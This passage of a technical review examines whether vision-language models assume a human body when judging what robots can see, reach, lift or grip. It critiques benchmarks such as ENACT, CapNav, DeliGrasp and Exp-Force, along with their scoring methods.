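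The benchmark has 8,972 questions, with sequences of 3 to 10 pictures. When ordering pictures, GPT-5 got 85% of the steps right in the shortest sequences and 47% in the longest, while people got about 94% and 95%. The models generally did better at ordering actions, but they fell behind people there too as the sequences got longer.

To look for human biases, Wang and colleagues changed the camera or the robot's appearance and tested GPT-5 mini on 300 questions for each change. The normal camera was 1.75 m above the floor.

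| Change | Ordering pictures | Ordering actions |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly narrower view | no significant change | no significant change |
| Much wider view or fisheye lens | significantly worse | significantly worse |
| Camera 0.5 m higher | 13 points worse | no significant change |
| Camera 0.25 m lower | no significant change | no significant change |
| White, skin-coloured or randomly coloured robot | no significant change | no significant change |

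The researchers conclude that VLMs prefer human-like views, presumably because people took most of the pictures in their training data. Making the simulated pictures more or less realistic had no significant effect, so GPT-5 mini wasn't responding to just any change in the images.

The results for wider views have another possible explanation. The researchers shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, and a wider view fits more of the room into the same space. The width is set by a camera setting called the aperture, which was normally 40 and went up to 80. If it works like the width of a camera's sensor, doubling it halves each object's width in the picture and leaves it with a quarter of its pixels. Any model might then do worse, even without a bias toward human views. People might also find fisheye pictures harder, so their scores on the same images would be a useful comparison.

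The camera heights cover only a small part of the range that matters for robots. The normal camera, at 1.75 m, was at the eye level of a tall person (about 1.86 m), and the lower camera, at 1.5 m, was at the eye level of a person about 1.6 m tall. Wang and colleagues didn't go lower because the relevant objects would have been out of sight. The results therefore don't show how well VLMs would perform with a camera at the height of a desktop arm or a small wheeled robot.

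### The robot's colour and its hands

GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5-241B, a large open-weight model, each did about equally well with every robot colour. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' understanding of the robot's actions doesn't depend on how its body looks. But the models could have answered most questions from the objects alone, such as whether the fridge was open, so the result doesn't show whether they identified which body they had or disregarded it. Colour also has no bearing on size or strength, so changing it shouldn't affect a model's judgements. Giving the robot much shorter arms would be a better test.

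GPT-5 mini was more accurate about the robot's right gripper than its left. When it ordered pictures, it mistook 9.4% of left-gripper actions for right-gripper ones, and 4.7% of right-gripper actions for left-gripper ones. Wang and colleagues link this to the fact that about 89% of people are right-handed.

The way they scored the picture-ordering version could produce the same pattern without any bias. The model arranges the pictures without naming a hand, and a program works out which actions that order implies. If the robot used its right gripper about twice as often as its left, a wrongly placed picture would be more likely to put a right-handed action where a left-handed one belonged than the reverse. The paper's printed examples mention the right gripper more often than the left. This may not be the whole explanation, since results were also better for the right gripper when the models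 ordered actions, but the figures should account for how often the robot used each gripper.

### Why a preferred viewpoint says little about strength

Even if VLMs prefer human-like views, this is evidence only about their visual perception. *ENACT* describes the robot's actions with 11 kinds of change, such as an object becoming open, cooked, covered or grasped, and none of them involves mass or force. Every question also shows actions that the robot carried out, so a model never has to judge whether the robot could do them. A VLM could be bad at following events seen from an unusual height and still judge correctly what a robot can lift, or the reverse.

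Camera height might affect lifting decisions indirectly, through estimates of size. Warren's experiment with the raised floor suggested that people judge the width of an opening in units of their own eye height. Suppose a VLM similarly estimates size as if its camera were at a human eye height of 1.6 m, when it is really 0.4 m above the floor. A box 0.4 m tall would reach the horizon in the picture, so the model would estimate its height as 1.6 m. A box four times as large in every direction has 64 times the volume, so the model could also greatly overestimate its mass. This error would come from a human-body default in vision, but *ENACT* can't show whether it happens because it doesn't test size estimates.

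### How people and models rate words

Psychologists also study bodily knowledge by asking people to rate words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Of the 18 scales, six covered the senses and five covered actions with different parts of the body (for example, how much someone experiences "flower" using actions of the torso). The other seven covered more general qualities, such as how exciting a word is and what size it suggests.

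People don't agree perfectly with each other, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as their standard. A model's agreement with people was not detectably worse than this in 16 of 28 cases on the general scales (seven scales for each of four models), 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six cases that met the standard for the senses or bodily actions.

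GPT-4 also met the standard on all seven general scales, including size. It could therefore match people's judgements of size while differing from them about how much the body is involved.

Xu and colleagues also compared how words relate to each other across several scales together. "Pasta", for example, should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". On this measure, the OpenAI models were only slightly less human-like for the senses than for general qualities, but much less human-like for bodily actions. The Google models were about equally poor for the senses and bodily actions. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, were closer to people on scales related to vision. They also differed from the text-only models in other ways, so the images may not be the only reason.

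A model that matches human ratings of bodily actions poorly may have a human-body default anyway. The ratings measure how strongly people connect a word with a part of the body, and a model can get this wrong while still assuming that whoever lifts a suitcase is a person. A perfect match would not show that the model has such a default, because the questions are about human experience, where a human answer is correct, and do not test what the model would answer for a robot.

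Models can learn to imitate these ratings without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words. They then compared how similar 1,572 words were to one another in the model's ratings and in people's. The correlation between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's agreement with people on bodily actions also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

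Training on human ratings makes a model more like a person, which may not help a robot. The scales cover actions of the mouth and feet, for example, and a robot arm has neither. Ratings made for a particular robot might be more useful, but the training would probably have to resemble the task. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers about the senses instead of on ratings, its agreement with people's ratings of bodily actions rose only from 0.11 to 0.14.

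## Planning tests with robots unlike people

A robot planner has to judge what a particular body can do with the things around it. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) tested this in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* by describing seven robots to VLMs and asking what each could do with the objects in a picture. Six of the robots were cylinders 0.3 m across and 0.5 m high that moved on the floor, and the seventh was a humanoid.

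Each small robot had one mechanism, for scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. The scooping robot, for example, could scoop up objects lighter than 1 kg and no wider than 0.3 m. The researchers described the humanoid only as having two arms, two legs and the same capabilities as a human.

The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest public models from their makers in September 2025, and ran each test five times. The pictures showed 100 different objects, including a book, a metal rod, a pebble and a tissue. Fourteen of the pictures came from videos filmed by real robots, and a video generator produced the rest. Human annotators supplied the answer key because the six mechanisms were imaginary additions to an existing robot and no robot carried out any of the actions.

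### Scoring an open-ended answer

For each picture, a model had to name the objects and the actions the robot could perform, without a list of actions to choose from, and say which objects went with which action. A program then compared the model's action names with the annotators', scoring each pair for similarity in meaning. It accepted scores above 0.45 as matches, which allowed for synonyms. If an action matched, the program compared the object names in the same way.

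Jones and colleagues combined the results into an F1 score, which depends on the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a robot can push ten objects, and a model lists five of them and nothing else. That gives five true positives and five false negatives, for a score of 10/15, or 0.67. A model that scores 0.5 with no false positives has found only a third of the objects.

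For the humanoid, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. Gemini did best for the small robots, with an average of 0.50. The models made few false positives and many false negatives for both kinds of robot. The main exceptions were lifting and cutting by the small robots.

A human-body default should produce the opposite pattern for small, weak robots, so on the face of it these results count against one.

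The models also did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction items. Jones and colleagues attribute this to training data full of people handling food and balls. If so, the models would do worse on construction items because the data covers them less, which could happen even if the models weren't wrongly assuming a human body.

### The humanoid's extra actions

The answer key for the humanoid contained only pushing, picking and lifting. The models generally did well on picking, but they often left out pushing and offered other human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal. A robot with human capabilities can do both, but the models got no credit for them, and each missing "push" counted as a false negative.

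Jones and colleagues suggest that the models omit correct actions because they are biased toward common human ones. But the models weren't told which three actions counted, so nothing prompted them to mention pushing a ball rather than throwing it. The program also didn't account for what one action implies about another. Anyone who can throw a ball can lift it, but the program would count "throw" as "lift" only if it scored the two words as similar enough.

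The models did much better at naming objects for the small pushing robot, and they suggested fewer actions outside the answer key. The researchers conclude that a short physical description keeps a model's suggestions within the robot's real abilities. This may be true, but the pushing robot's description included the word "push", while the humanoid's named none of the three actions. A fairer comparison would mention pushing in both descriptions.

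### Where the models ignored stated limits

GPT-5 and Claude often claimed the lifting robot could lift things on the floor. The researchers intended it to lift only objects above its body, and according to its description it could lift things "as long as I can get underneath them". Since the robot was half a metre tall, it couldn't get under a ball on the floor. But the models had to infer this from the robot's height, and they may have assumed a thin plate sliding under the ball instead. Gemini made this mistake less often.

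The published description of the lifting robot doesn't include a payload, so this part of the study can't test assumptions about weight. It also rests on very little data. By Jones and colleagues' counts, only one object was liftable for this robot, and it appeared 11 times among the 774 labelled appearances of objects. A model that found all 11 but also labelled 5% of the others liftable would make about 38 false positives and get an F1 score of only 0.37.

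There was more data on cutting, with 39 suitable objects. The description limited the robot to cutting paper, plastic and wood, but the models' answers also included a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. Jones and colleagues think the models may lack an understanding of materials. But golf balls have plastic covers, many screwdrivers have plastic handles, and some paint pots are entirely plastic, so the models may have applied the description more literally than the annotators did.

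Unlike the absurd measurements in *QuantiPhy*, the limits on these robots were perfectly ordinary, so the models had no good reason to ignore them.

### Why false positives were rare

A model can make a false positive only with an object that the robot can't handle, and several of these robots could handle nearly every object. The table is based on the assumption that the annotators judged all 774 appearances for every robot. Its last column gives the score a model would get by predicting that the robot can handle every object.

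| Robot and action | Appearances that allow the action | Other appearances | F1 for claiming everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, each action | 735 or 736 | 38 or 39 | 0.97 |
| Small robot, push | 735 | 39 | 0.97 |
| Small robot, pick | 533 | 241 | 0.82 |
| Small robot, collect | 507 | 267 | 0.79 |
| Small robot, scoop | 499 | 275 | 0.78 |
| Small robot, cut | 253 | 521 | 0.49 |
| Small robot, lift | 11 | 763 | 0.03 |

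Claiming everything would give an average score of about 0.65 for the small robots, compared with 0.50 for Gemini. The comparison is rough, because the researchers may have averaged the scores differently. Even so, a model that treated every small robot like a person could have done better on this test than the three VLMs.

The choice of objects also made a human-body default hard to detect. The annotators judged that the scooping robot could scoop 76 of the 100 objects, so at most 24 could have produced the predicted error, and some of those were probably too wide rather than too heavy. Lifting and cutting by the small robots produced the most false positives, but these actions were also possible with the fewest objects. The models may have been no more cautious about the other actions and had fewer chances to overstate what a robot could do.

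Jones and colleagues interpret the many false negatives as caution, which makes a robot safer but leaves some of its abilities unused. Caution may explain part of the result for the small robots, but it fits the humanoid less well, because there is little risk in predicting that a robot with human capabilities can push a ball.

The stated limits may have prevented some false positives, and a limit applied correctly doesn't cause misses. A limit could cause misses if the model got the mass wrong, for instance by estimating a 0.8 kg object at 1.2 kg and ruling it out for the scooping robot. The models didn't give their mass estimates, so there is no way to check whether this happened.

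The open-ended questions probably caused a large share of the misses. A model could overlook an object, give it an unexpected name, or leave out an obvious action, and each would look the same as wrongly ruling out something the robot could do. For the humanoid, this seems a better explanation than caution. For the small robots, it is harder to choose between the two explanations because the models offered fewer actions outside the answer key.

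### When a test hides what a model can do

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give a general account of this problem. They distinguish performance (how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard on some task) from competence (its ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions). A nervous student can fail a test on material she knows, and a cheating student can pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily consider that a language model might pass without competence, but tend to overlook that a competent model might fail, which they call "auxiliary oversight".

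Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary task demand" for an extra requirement that a test adds to the skill being tested, and one of their examples concerns grammar. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or they can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. In an experiment, Hu and Frank found that the direct question often gave worse results. Answering it requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from following the grammar.

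In the robot test, guessing which actions the annotators had in mind was a demand of this kind. The annotators knew which labels counted, but the models had to produce them unprompted. In a similar example from Millière and Rathkopf, people did better than language models on complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher first gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

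Jones and colleagues report a small experiment that supports this reading. When they added a simple task to the prompt, such as "tidy the room", the average score for the small robots on the real videos rose by 0.03 to 0.1. The robots' bodies hadn't changed, so at least some of the misses came from how the researchers had asked. Asking "Can this robot push the pebble?" about every object would remove much more of the demand. It would also show whether the models accept suggested actions too readily.

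Task demands don't excuse every error. When a model marks a ball on the floor as liftable, the answer is definite, and an unfamiliar list of labels doesn't explain why it is wrong. Millière and Rathkopf's argument applies to successes as well as errors, so the low number of false positives doesn't prove competence either, because a model that assigns very few labels will rarely assign a wrong one.

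### Stated payloads

The same three models look far less cautious in a test from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). In one example, the prompt describes a robot that can carry 10 kg in each arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and cannot lift anything over 20 kg. The model then has to point to the objects in a picture that meet these limits. Other prompts cover constraints such as the type of gripper, the robot's range of movement, or the need to keep something sterile.

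Across the models tested, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the stated limits. Jindal and colleagues counted an answer as a violation if even one point landed on a forbidden object, and they kept only pictures in which people agreed there was at least one such object. If every picture contained three forbidden objects and a model wrongly picked each one 15% of the time, it would violate the limits in about 39% of pictures, even though it rejected most forbidden objects.

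This scoring is almost the reverse of the scoring for the small robots. A model that points to nothing commits no violations, and the scoring doesn't count the permitted objects it misses. Most of the difference between the two studies could come from the choice of pictures and the scoring, so they don't show that the models are cautious about small robots and reckless about large ones.

The 20 kg limit in the example is also roughly what a person can lift, going by the invented figure used earlier for the three robots. A model that ignored the robot's payload and assumed a human body would therefore still apply the right limit. If it chose a forbidden object anyway, it probably misjudged the object's weight or pointed inaccurately. An image generator made the pictures, so the objects have no real mass, and whether a box weighs more than 20 kg depends on what people expect such a box to weigh.

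Jindal and colleagues found that all the models, including the smaller ones, did better when they had more time to reason before answering. Training models on written reasoning about a robot's limits helped further, and these models did better than all the commercial ones. At least some of the violations therefore happened because the models didn't work through the robot's limits.

No published test appears to vary a robot's strength alone. The prompts used by Jindal and colleagues include payloads, but the pictures and the other limits change along with them. The tests also include no robots much stronger than people, with the possible exception of the small robot that could push objects heavier than itself. The description of that robot didn't say how heavy the objects were. The prediction that models will underestimate strong robots is therefore still untested.

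A suitable test would change only the robot's payload, for example from 0.5 to 3, 20 and 100 kg, and keep the picture and question the same. Half of the prompts could also state each object's mass, to separate errors about the object from errors about the robot. The heaviest load a model accepts should rise in proportion to the payload if the model adapts fully to the robot, and stay near 20 kg if it always assumes a person is lifting.

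### How far an arm can reach

Researchers have paid more attention to robots' reach than to their strength. *PhysVLM* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model that receives both the ordinary camera image and a picture of the space a robot can reach.

To make this picture, a program first works out every position that the robot's hand can take. For each joint, a matrix describes how the next part of the arm is placed relative to the last, given the joint's angle. Multiplying the matrices for all n joints gives the position of the hand relative to the base:

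T = T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

The program repeats this for many combinations of angles within the joints' limits, and stores the results as a grid of small cubes that the hand can reach. Joint limits can put points close to the shoulder out of reach. For example, an arm might have two links of 40 and 30 cm and an elbow that can't bend past a right angle. Its hand is 70 cm from the shoulder when the elbow is straight and 50 cm when the elbow is fully bent, so it can't reach anything closer than 50 cm.

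A depth camera then measures where each visible point in the scene lies. The program checks whether each point falls inside the grid and shades unreachable areas grey. The VLM doesn't need the arm's link lengths or joint limits, because the shading works the same way for every arm.

On 1,300 questions about six robot arms, Zhou and colleagues' model scored 71.0 and GPT-4o scored 57.0. Adding the shaded picture to GPT-4o's prompt raised its score to 61.3. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the shaded picture with a plain depth image, their own model's score on the simulated arms fell from 74.8 to 62.4. The model evidently needs information about how far the arm can reach as well as how far away things are.

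The researchers then asked models to plan tasks such as putting one object into another. When some objects were out of reach, the correct plan had the robot move closer first. The table gives the percentage of successful plans.

| Model | All objects in reach | Some out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 35.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5 | 23.2 |
| PhysVLM | 69.2 | 48.4 |

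GPT-4o did better than PhysVLM when all objects were within reach, but its success rate fell by more than half when some were out of reach. PhysVLM's success rate fell by less than a third, though more than half of its plans still failed.

The errors of the other models look like false positives, since they planned to grasp things that the robot couldn't reach. A human-body default would predict this for a short arm, but a simpler explanation is that the models learned from writing that leaves out the step of moving closer. People rarely write that someone walked over to a table before picking up a cup, just as they rarely write that bananas are yellow, because readers take both for granted. A model that learned from such writing might omit the step for any robot, even one with very long arms. GPT-4o also normally worked from an ordinary picture, which doesn't show how far a particular arm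 extends, so the comparison is partly between a model that had this information and one that didn't.

### One building and five bodies

Researchers can test whether a model adapts to a body by keeping the task the same and changing only the body. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for indoor navigation in *CapNav*. They showed 13 VLMs video tours of 45 buildings and asked whether a person or robot could get from one place to another, and by what route. Each of the 473 tasks came in five versions, for an adult without a disability, a wheelchair user, a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a sweeping robot. The prompt included the person's or robot's dimensions and whether they could, for example, climb stairs or open doors.

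The models averaged 57.8 out of 100 for the adult and 39.1 for the humanoid, which couldn't climb stairs and needed a passage at least 0.9 m wide. Su and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the limits on movement get tighter. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because one quarter of the score is an F1 score for judging which tasks are possible. A model that always answered "possible" would get very different results for different bodies.

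| Body | Tasks it can complete | F1 for always answering "possible" | Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% | 1.00 | 86.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 97% | 0.98 | 61.2 |
| Sweeping robot | 57% | 0.73 | 70.9 |
| Wheelchair user | 48% | 0.65 | 65.5 |
| Humanoid robot | 22% | 0.36 | 54.5 |

The four-legged robot is the most informative case. It can go nearly everywhere the adult can, so treating it as a person would have worked well, but Gemini scored 25 points lower with the robot than with the adult. Gemini may have been too cautious, since the robot couldn't open doors and the models often reported closed doors that weren't there. But a quarter of the score depends on the explanations a model gives for "impossible" answers, so Gemini could have lost most of those points through even a few wrong ones.

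The researchers also checked 1,500 answers for errors. A model contradicted the description of the robot's body in only 10 answers, for instance by giving the robot an ability it lacked, and all 10 came from smaller open models. A model overlooked a physical dimension, such as the width of a doorway that was too narrow, in 191 answers. The models were much better at noticing stairs than tight spaces.

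This suggests that the models can set aside the assumption of a human body when the prompt rules out an action. A person can climb stairs, and the models mostly accepted that the humanoid could not. They had more trouble comparing a number in the prompt with something they could only see. A payload limit requires a similar comparison, since the model has to estimate the object's mass before it can apply the limit. But the profiles in *CapNav* cover size and movement and leave out strength, so the results may not carry over to lifting.

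A small training experiment suggests that correcting one kind of error can produce the other. After Su and colleagues trained an open model on extra examples, its score rose from 45.3 to 55.2 and it took more account of dimensions, but it also began to reject narrow passages that were wide enough to pass through.

### Checking a plan against the hardware

Because a model may be wrong about the robot's body, engineers can also stop it from making decisions that depend on that body. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) describes a system built this way for a simulated Franka Research 3 arm.

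In this system, GPT-5 mini reads a summary of the scene and writes a plan that contains no measurements. The plan can specify the object to pick up, where to put it, which side to approach from and what to avoid. The system rejects any plan that includes a coordinate, a joint angle or a gripper width. Ordinary programs then calculate the movements from the camera's measurements and a model of the arm, and check for collisions and positions the arm can't reach. If the attempt fails, GPT-5 mini gets a short description of the problem and can change the plan.

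The full system completed 37 of 40 tasks, which included picking up partly hidden objects, putting objects into a container and carrying out several steps in a row. A comparison system completed 4. It had the same hardware checks and lacked only a small VLM that helped to identify objects and confirm the result, so the difference measures what that VLM contributed. To measure the value of the hardware checks, Tankersley and colleagues would have to run the system without them. The tasks also involved small blocks on a table, which would hardly test the arm's payload.

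Checks of this kind can catch false positives, such as a plan to grasp something out of reach, but they miss false negatives, where the model never proposes a plan that would have worked. If a model treated a powerful robot as no stronger than a person, its plan might include getting help with a 40 kg crate, and the checks would not show that the robot could have lifted it alone.

### Newer models on a single robot

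Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and models have since become much better at controlling robots. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts each at stacking bowls, storing something in a safe, sorting objects and putting the cap on a pen. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Claude Opus 5. Gains that large between successive models make the F1 scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a poor guide to what current models would do with the same small robots.

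But all the attempts used the same pair of arms, so the results can't show whether the newer models adapt better to a different body. A model could improve at stacking bowls because it sees more accurately or recovers better from mistakes. A safeguard also adjusted any command beyond the robot's limits, such as opening the gripper wider than it can go, so a model could succeed without taking those limits into account.

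Leet and colleagues cite another team's tests in which GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and the team eventually had to stop. Leet and colleagues' own software makes the robot replaceable, so researchers could run the same tasks on a weaker or stronger arm without rebuilding the whole test.

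## Robot trials of grip force, gripper width and speed

Lifting an object requires choosing how hard a robot's gripper squeezes, where its fingers go and how fast the arm moves. Researchers have used language models to make some of these choices, and physical trials can show whether the resulting numbers suit the robot.

### How hard a gripper has to squeeze

When a gripper with two fingers lifts a box by its sides, friction is all that holds the box up. If the fingers press with a combined force F, friction can support a weight of up to μF. The coefficient of friction, μ, is low for slippery pairs of surfaces and high for surfaces that grip each other well. The weight of the box is mg, its mass multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity, so the box stays in the gripper only if μF is at least mg. The smallest force that works is therefore:

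F = mg / μ

If μ is 0.5, the 2 kg bag from the earlier examples needs a force of 2 × 9.81 / 0.5, or about 39 N. A more slippery bag, with a μ of 0.25, needs about 78 N. Accelerating the bag upwards takes slightly more force.

The same formula gives the heaviest object a gripper can hold by friction, μF/g, where F is now the gripper's maximum force. This limit is separate from the arm's payload, so a strong arm with a weak gripper will drop things the arm could carry, especially slippery ones.

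### Estimating mass and friction from a name

In *DeliGrasp*, Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024) used this formula to let GPT-4 set a gripper's force. They gave GPT-4 the object's name and its width, measured by a camera. GPT-4 filled in a form with estimates of the object's mass, stiffness and coefficient of friction, then wrote a short program that calculated the force. The gripper closed in small steps and pressed harder each time until it reached that force. The stiffness estimate helped set the size of the steps, so the force rose more slowly for a raspberry than for a mandarin.

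The researchers tested 12 objects, from a 0.8 g paper plane to a 900 g bag of rice, with 10 tries for each. A try failed if the object slipped or was damaged in a specified way, such as cracks in a taco shell. DeliGrasp succeeded in 80% of tries. When GPT-4 chose the forces directly, without estimating mass and friction first, the success rate was 70%.

Methods without a language model succeeded in 28.3% to 55% of tries. Squeezing everything at the gripper's full force of 16 N did worst. Fixed force targets also worked badly, because the gripper crushed the raspberry at 10 N and dropped the avocado at 2 N. The best of these methods started at 0.5 N and tightened the grip when it detected slipping. The 55% may understate its potential, since the gripper's force sensing was much coarser than in the studies that developed the method.

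The table gives GPT-4's estimates for five of the objects. The "reference force" is the formula's result using the object's true mass and a cautious coefficient of friction of about 1/3, which the researchers used for every object.

| Object | True mass | GPT-4's mass | GPT-4's μ | GPT-4's force | Reference force | Successes in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper plane | 0.8 g | 5 g | 0.5 | 0.10 N | 0.02 N | 10 |
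| Avocado | 204 g | 200 g | 0.5 | 3.9 N | 6.0 N | 9 |
| Bag of noodles | 191 g | 500 g | 0.4 | 12.3 N | 5.6 N | 7 |
| Spray bottle | 250 g | 500 g | 0.4 | 12.2 N | 7.4 N | 6 |
| Bag of rice | 900 g | 1,000 g | 0.5 | 19.6 N | 26.5 N | 0 |

The reference forces are rough estimates. The avocado usually stayed in the gripper even when gripped with less than its reference force, so its real coefficient of friction must have been above 1/3. The spray bottle often slipped even when gripped with more than its reference force, probably because it was large and flexible and twisted in the fingers, which the formula does not account for.

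GPT-4 overestimated nine of the 12 masses, but some of its estimates were reasonable given the words it had. In these cases, its learned prior was about right for the kind of object but wrong for the particular one tested. Noodles, for example, often come in 500 g bags. An ordinary sheet of A4 paper weighs about 5 g, so 5 g is a good guess for a paper plane, but the researchers' plane was unusually small.

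More accurate mass estimates didn't lead to more successful grasps. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on comparisons between household objects, and had it compare each object with a lighter and a heavier one before estimating its mass. This cut the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.35, but the grasp success rate was 75%, slightly below GPT-4's. For the bag of noodles, the estimated mass fell to 200 g and the force to 4.9 N, and the bag slipped more often. GPT-4's overestimates of mass had apparently offset its overestimates of friction.

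Accurate mass estimates helped much more with unusual objects. When asked to pick up a "larger avocado" of about 306 g, GPT-4 still estimated 200 g, and the gripper succeeded in 2 of 10 tries. The retrained GPT-3.5 estimated 300 g, and the gripper succeeded every time. In its first attempt, GPT-4 seems to have used the typical weight of an avocado without adjusting for the word "larger".

### A bag of rice and a 16 N limit

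Every version of DeliGrasp failed all 10 tries with the bag of rice. With a coefficient of friction of 1/3, holding the 0.9 kg bag takes about 26.5 N (0.9 × 9.81 × 3), and the gripper could supply at most 16 N. By the same calculation, the gripper could hold at most about 0.54 kg, although its UR5 arm has a payload of 5 kg.

GPT-4's estimates for the bag led to a force of 19.6 N. Correcting only the mass estimate would have lowered this to 17.7 N, and correcting only the friction estimate would have raised it to 29.4 N. All three forces exceed the gripper's limit of 16 N, so if the formula is right, better estimates could not have made the grasp work. The correct response was to report that the gripper was too weak.

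Xie and colleagues stated the 16 N limit in both of their prompts, but GPT-4 didn't use it. The planning tests with stated payloads found similar violations, but this one is easier to explain because the researchers supplied the formula, told GPT-4 that departures from it were uncommon, and gave it no way to decline a grasp. A model that assumed a human body would also have treated a 1 kg bag as easy to lift, but GPT-4 could have produced 19.6 N just by following its instructions.

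The 16 N limit may not fully explain the failure either. When the gripper squeezed as hard as it could, it lifted the rice in 2 of 10 tries, which would be impossible if the coefficient of friction were 1/3. It also lifted a 925 g piece of wood in all 10 tries when the model estimated the wood's mass at 1,000 g. Holding the wood with 16 N requires a coefficient of friction of at least 0.57. The fingers probably gripped the wood better than the bag, and the wood had no loose contents to shift.

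The paper also lists an output force of 20.8 N for the rice, above the gripper's stated maximum of 16 N. The motors might not have been able to produce the commanded force, or the 16 N limit might apply to each finger, in which case the two fingers together could have supplied enough.

### Soft fingers and a formula for hard ones

Xie and colleagues had to give GPT-4 the friction formula, but newer models use it without being told to. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this made them squeeze too hard. The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro with a gripper whose soft fingers bend around an object. Each model received a picture of the object, a description and picture of the gripper, and a reference picture to show scale, and had to predict the smallest force that would lift the object.

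To measure the true minimum grip force, the researchers had the robot start lifting each object with a force of 0.25 N and tighten its grip by about 2 mm whenever its sensors detected slipping. They used this method for 129 household objects, and set the force by remote control for ten on which the automatic method failed.

One of the objects was a 236 g box of crackers, which needed about 2 N of grip force. The model guessed a coefficient of friction of about 0.6, applied the formula for rigid surfaces, and got 5.5 N, enough to crush the box. With the true mass, that coefficient gives only 3.9 N, so the guessed friction accounts for about half of the excess. The rest may have come from a safety margin or an overestimate of the mass.

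Soft fingers hold things partly by wrapping around them, so they need less force than the rigid formula predicts. Dividing the weight of the cracker box by the 2 N that held it gives an effective friction coefficient of about 1.2. The effective coefficient was above 1 for most of the 129 objects. Shang and colleagues consider this mismatch the main reason the models overestimated force.

### Learning from the gripper's own past grasps

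The researchers then added examples of past grasps to the prompt. For each new object, a program found the six or seven other objects most similar in appearance and description. The VLM received their pictures, masses and measured forces, and used them to predict the force for the new object. The table shows the average error in newtons.

| Model | No examples | With similar examples | Reduction |
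|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 | 0.56 | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.14 | 0.46 | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.52 | 0.43 | 72% |

For the cracker box, the model used a 612 g box of muffin mix and a 133 g box of toothpaste as references, which had similar smooth cardboard surfaces. It no longer had to guess a coefficient of friction, because the measured forces already reflected how the soft fingers behaved.

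Most of the improvement seems to come from having measurements of this gripper. Small networks that Shang and colleagues trained on the same measurements had average errors of 0.50 and 0.51 N, only slightly worse than the best VLM's. The VLMs also helped, since letting the VLM reason about the similar examples worked better than averaging their forces.

In tests on the real robot, Gemini-3-Flash chose forces for 30 new objects, with five trials each. The researchers counted a force as too high if it was more than three times the minimum or at least 4 N above it. Without examples, 63% of the forces were appropriate, 34% were too high and 3% were too low. With examples, 87.3% were appropriate, 1.3% were too high and 11.3% were too low. The examples therefore reduced crushing but increased slipping, which is probably a good trade because the gripper recovered from every slip when the researchers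 switched on a program that tightened its grip.

### A human hand or the wrong kind of gripper

The VLMs in *Exp-Force* overestimated the force that a soft-fingered gripper needed. Their reasoning suggests that they relied on textbook physics and possibly assumed that all grippers are alike. They don't seem to have defaulted to a human body. People's fingertips are soft too, so a model that pictured a human hand would probably have expected better grip and chosen a lower force. A formula for rigid contact also fits a typical robot gripper, which has hard fingers, better than it fits a hand.

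The description of the gripper was evidently not enough to correct this, since it was in the prompt when the models made their original errors. Once the prompt included similar examples, removing the description raised the average error by at most 0.034 N. Shang and colleagues suggest that the examples already contain the relevant information about the gripper. They didn't test removing the description from prompts without examples, so it is unclear whether the description alone helped.

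The trials also used only one gripper. To test whether the models adapt to the robot's body, researchers could show them the same pictures with descriptions of a soft gripper and a hard one. Choosing the same force for both, rather than less for the soft one, would suggest that a model relies on a fixed assumption about gripping.

A robot can also measure some of these properties itself. In *PhyPush*, Fujii, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate an object's mass and friction from how the robot's hand slows down and speeds up during a single push across a table, without a language model or a force sensor. They trained it only in simulation, and it worked on a real arm with 47 combinations of object, weight and surface, though in simulated tests it was much less accurate for objects heavier than those in its training data. The mass estimate could be used directly in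 the formula for grip force, but the formula also requires the friction between the object and the gripper's fingers, and the network estimates the friction between the object and the table.

### Mugs that fit a hand but not a gripper

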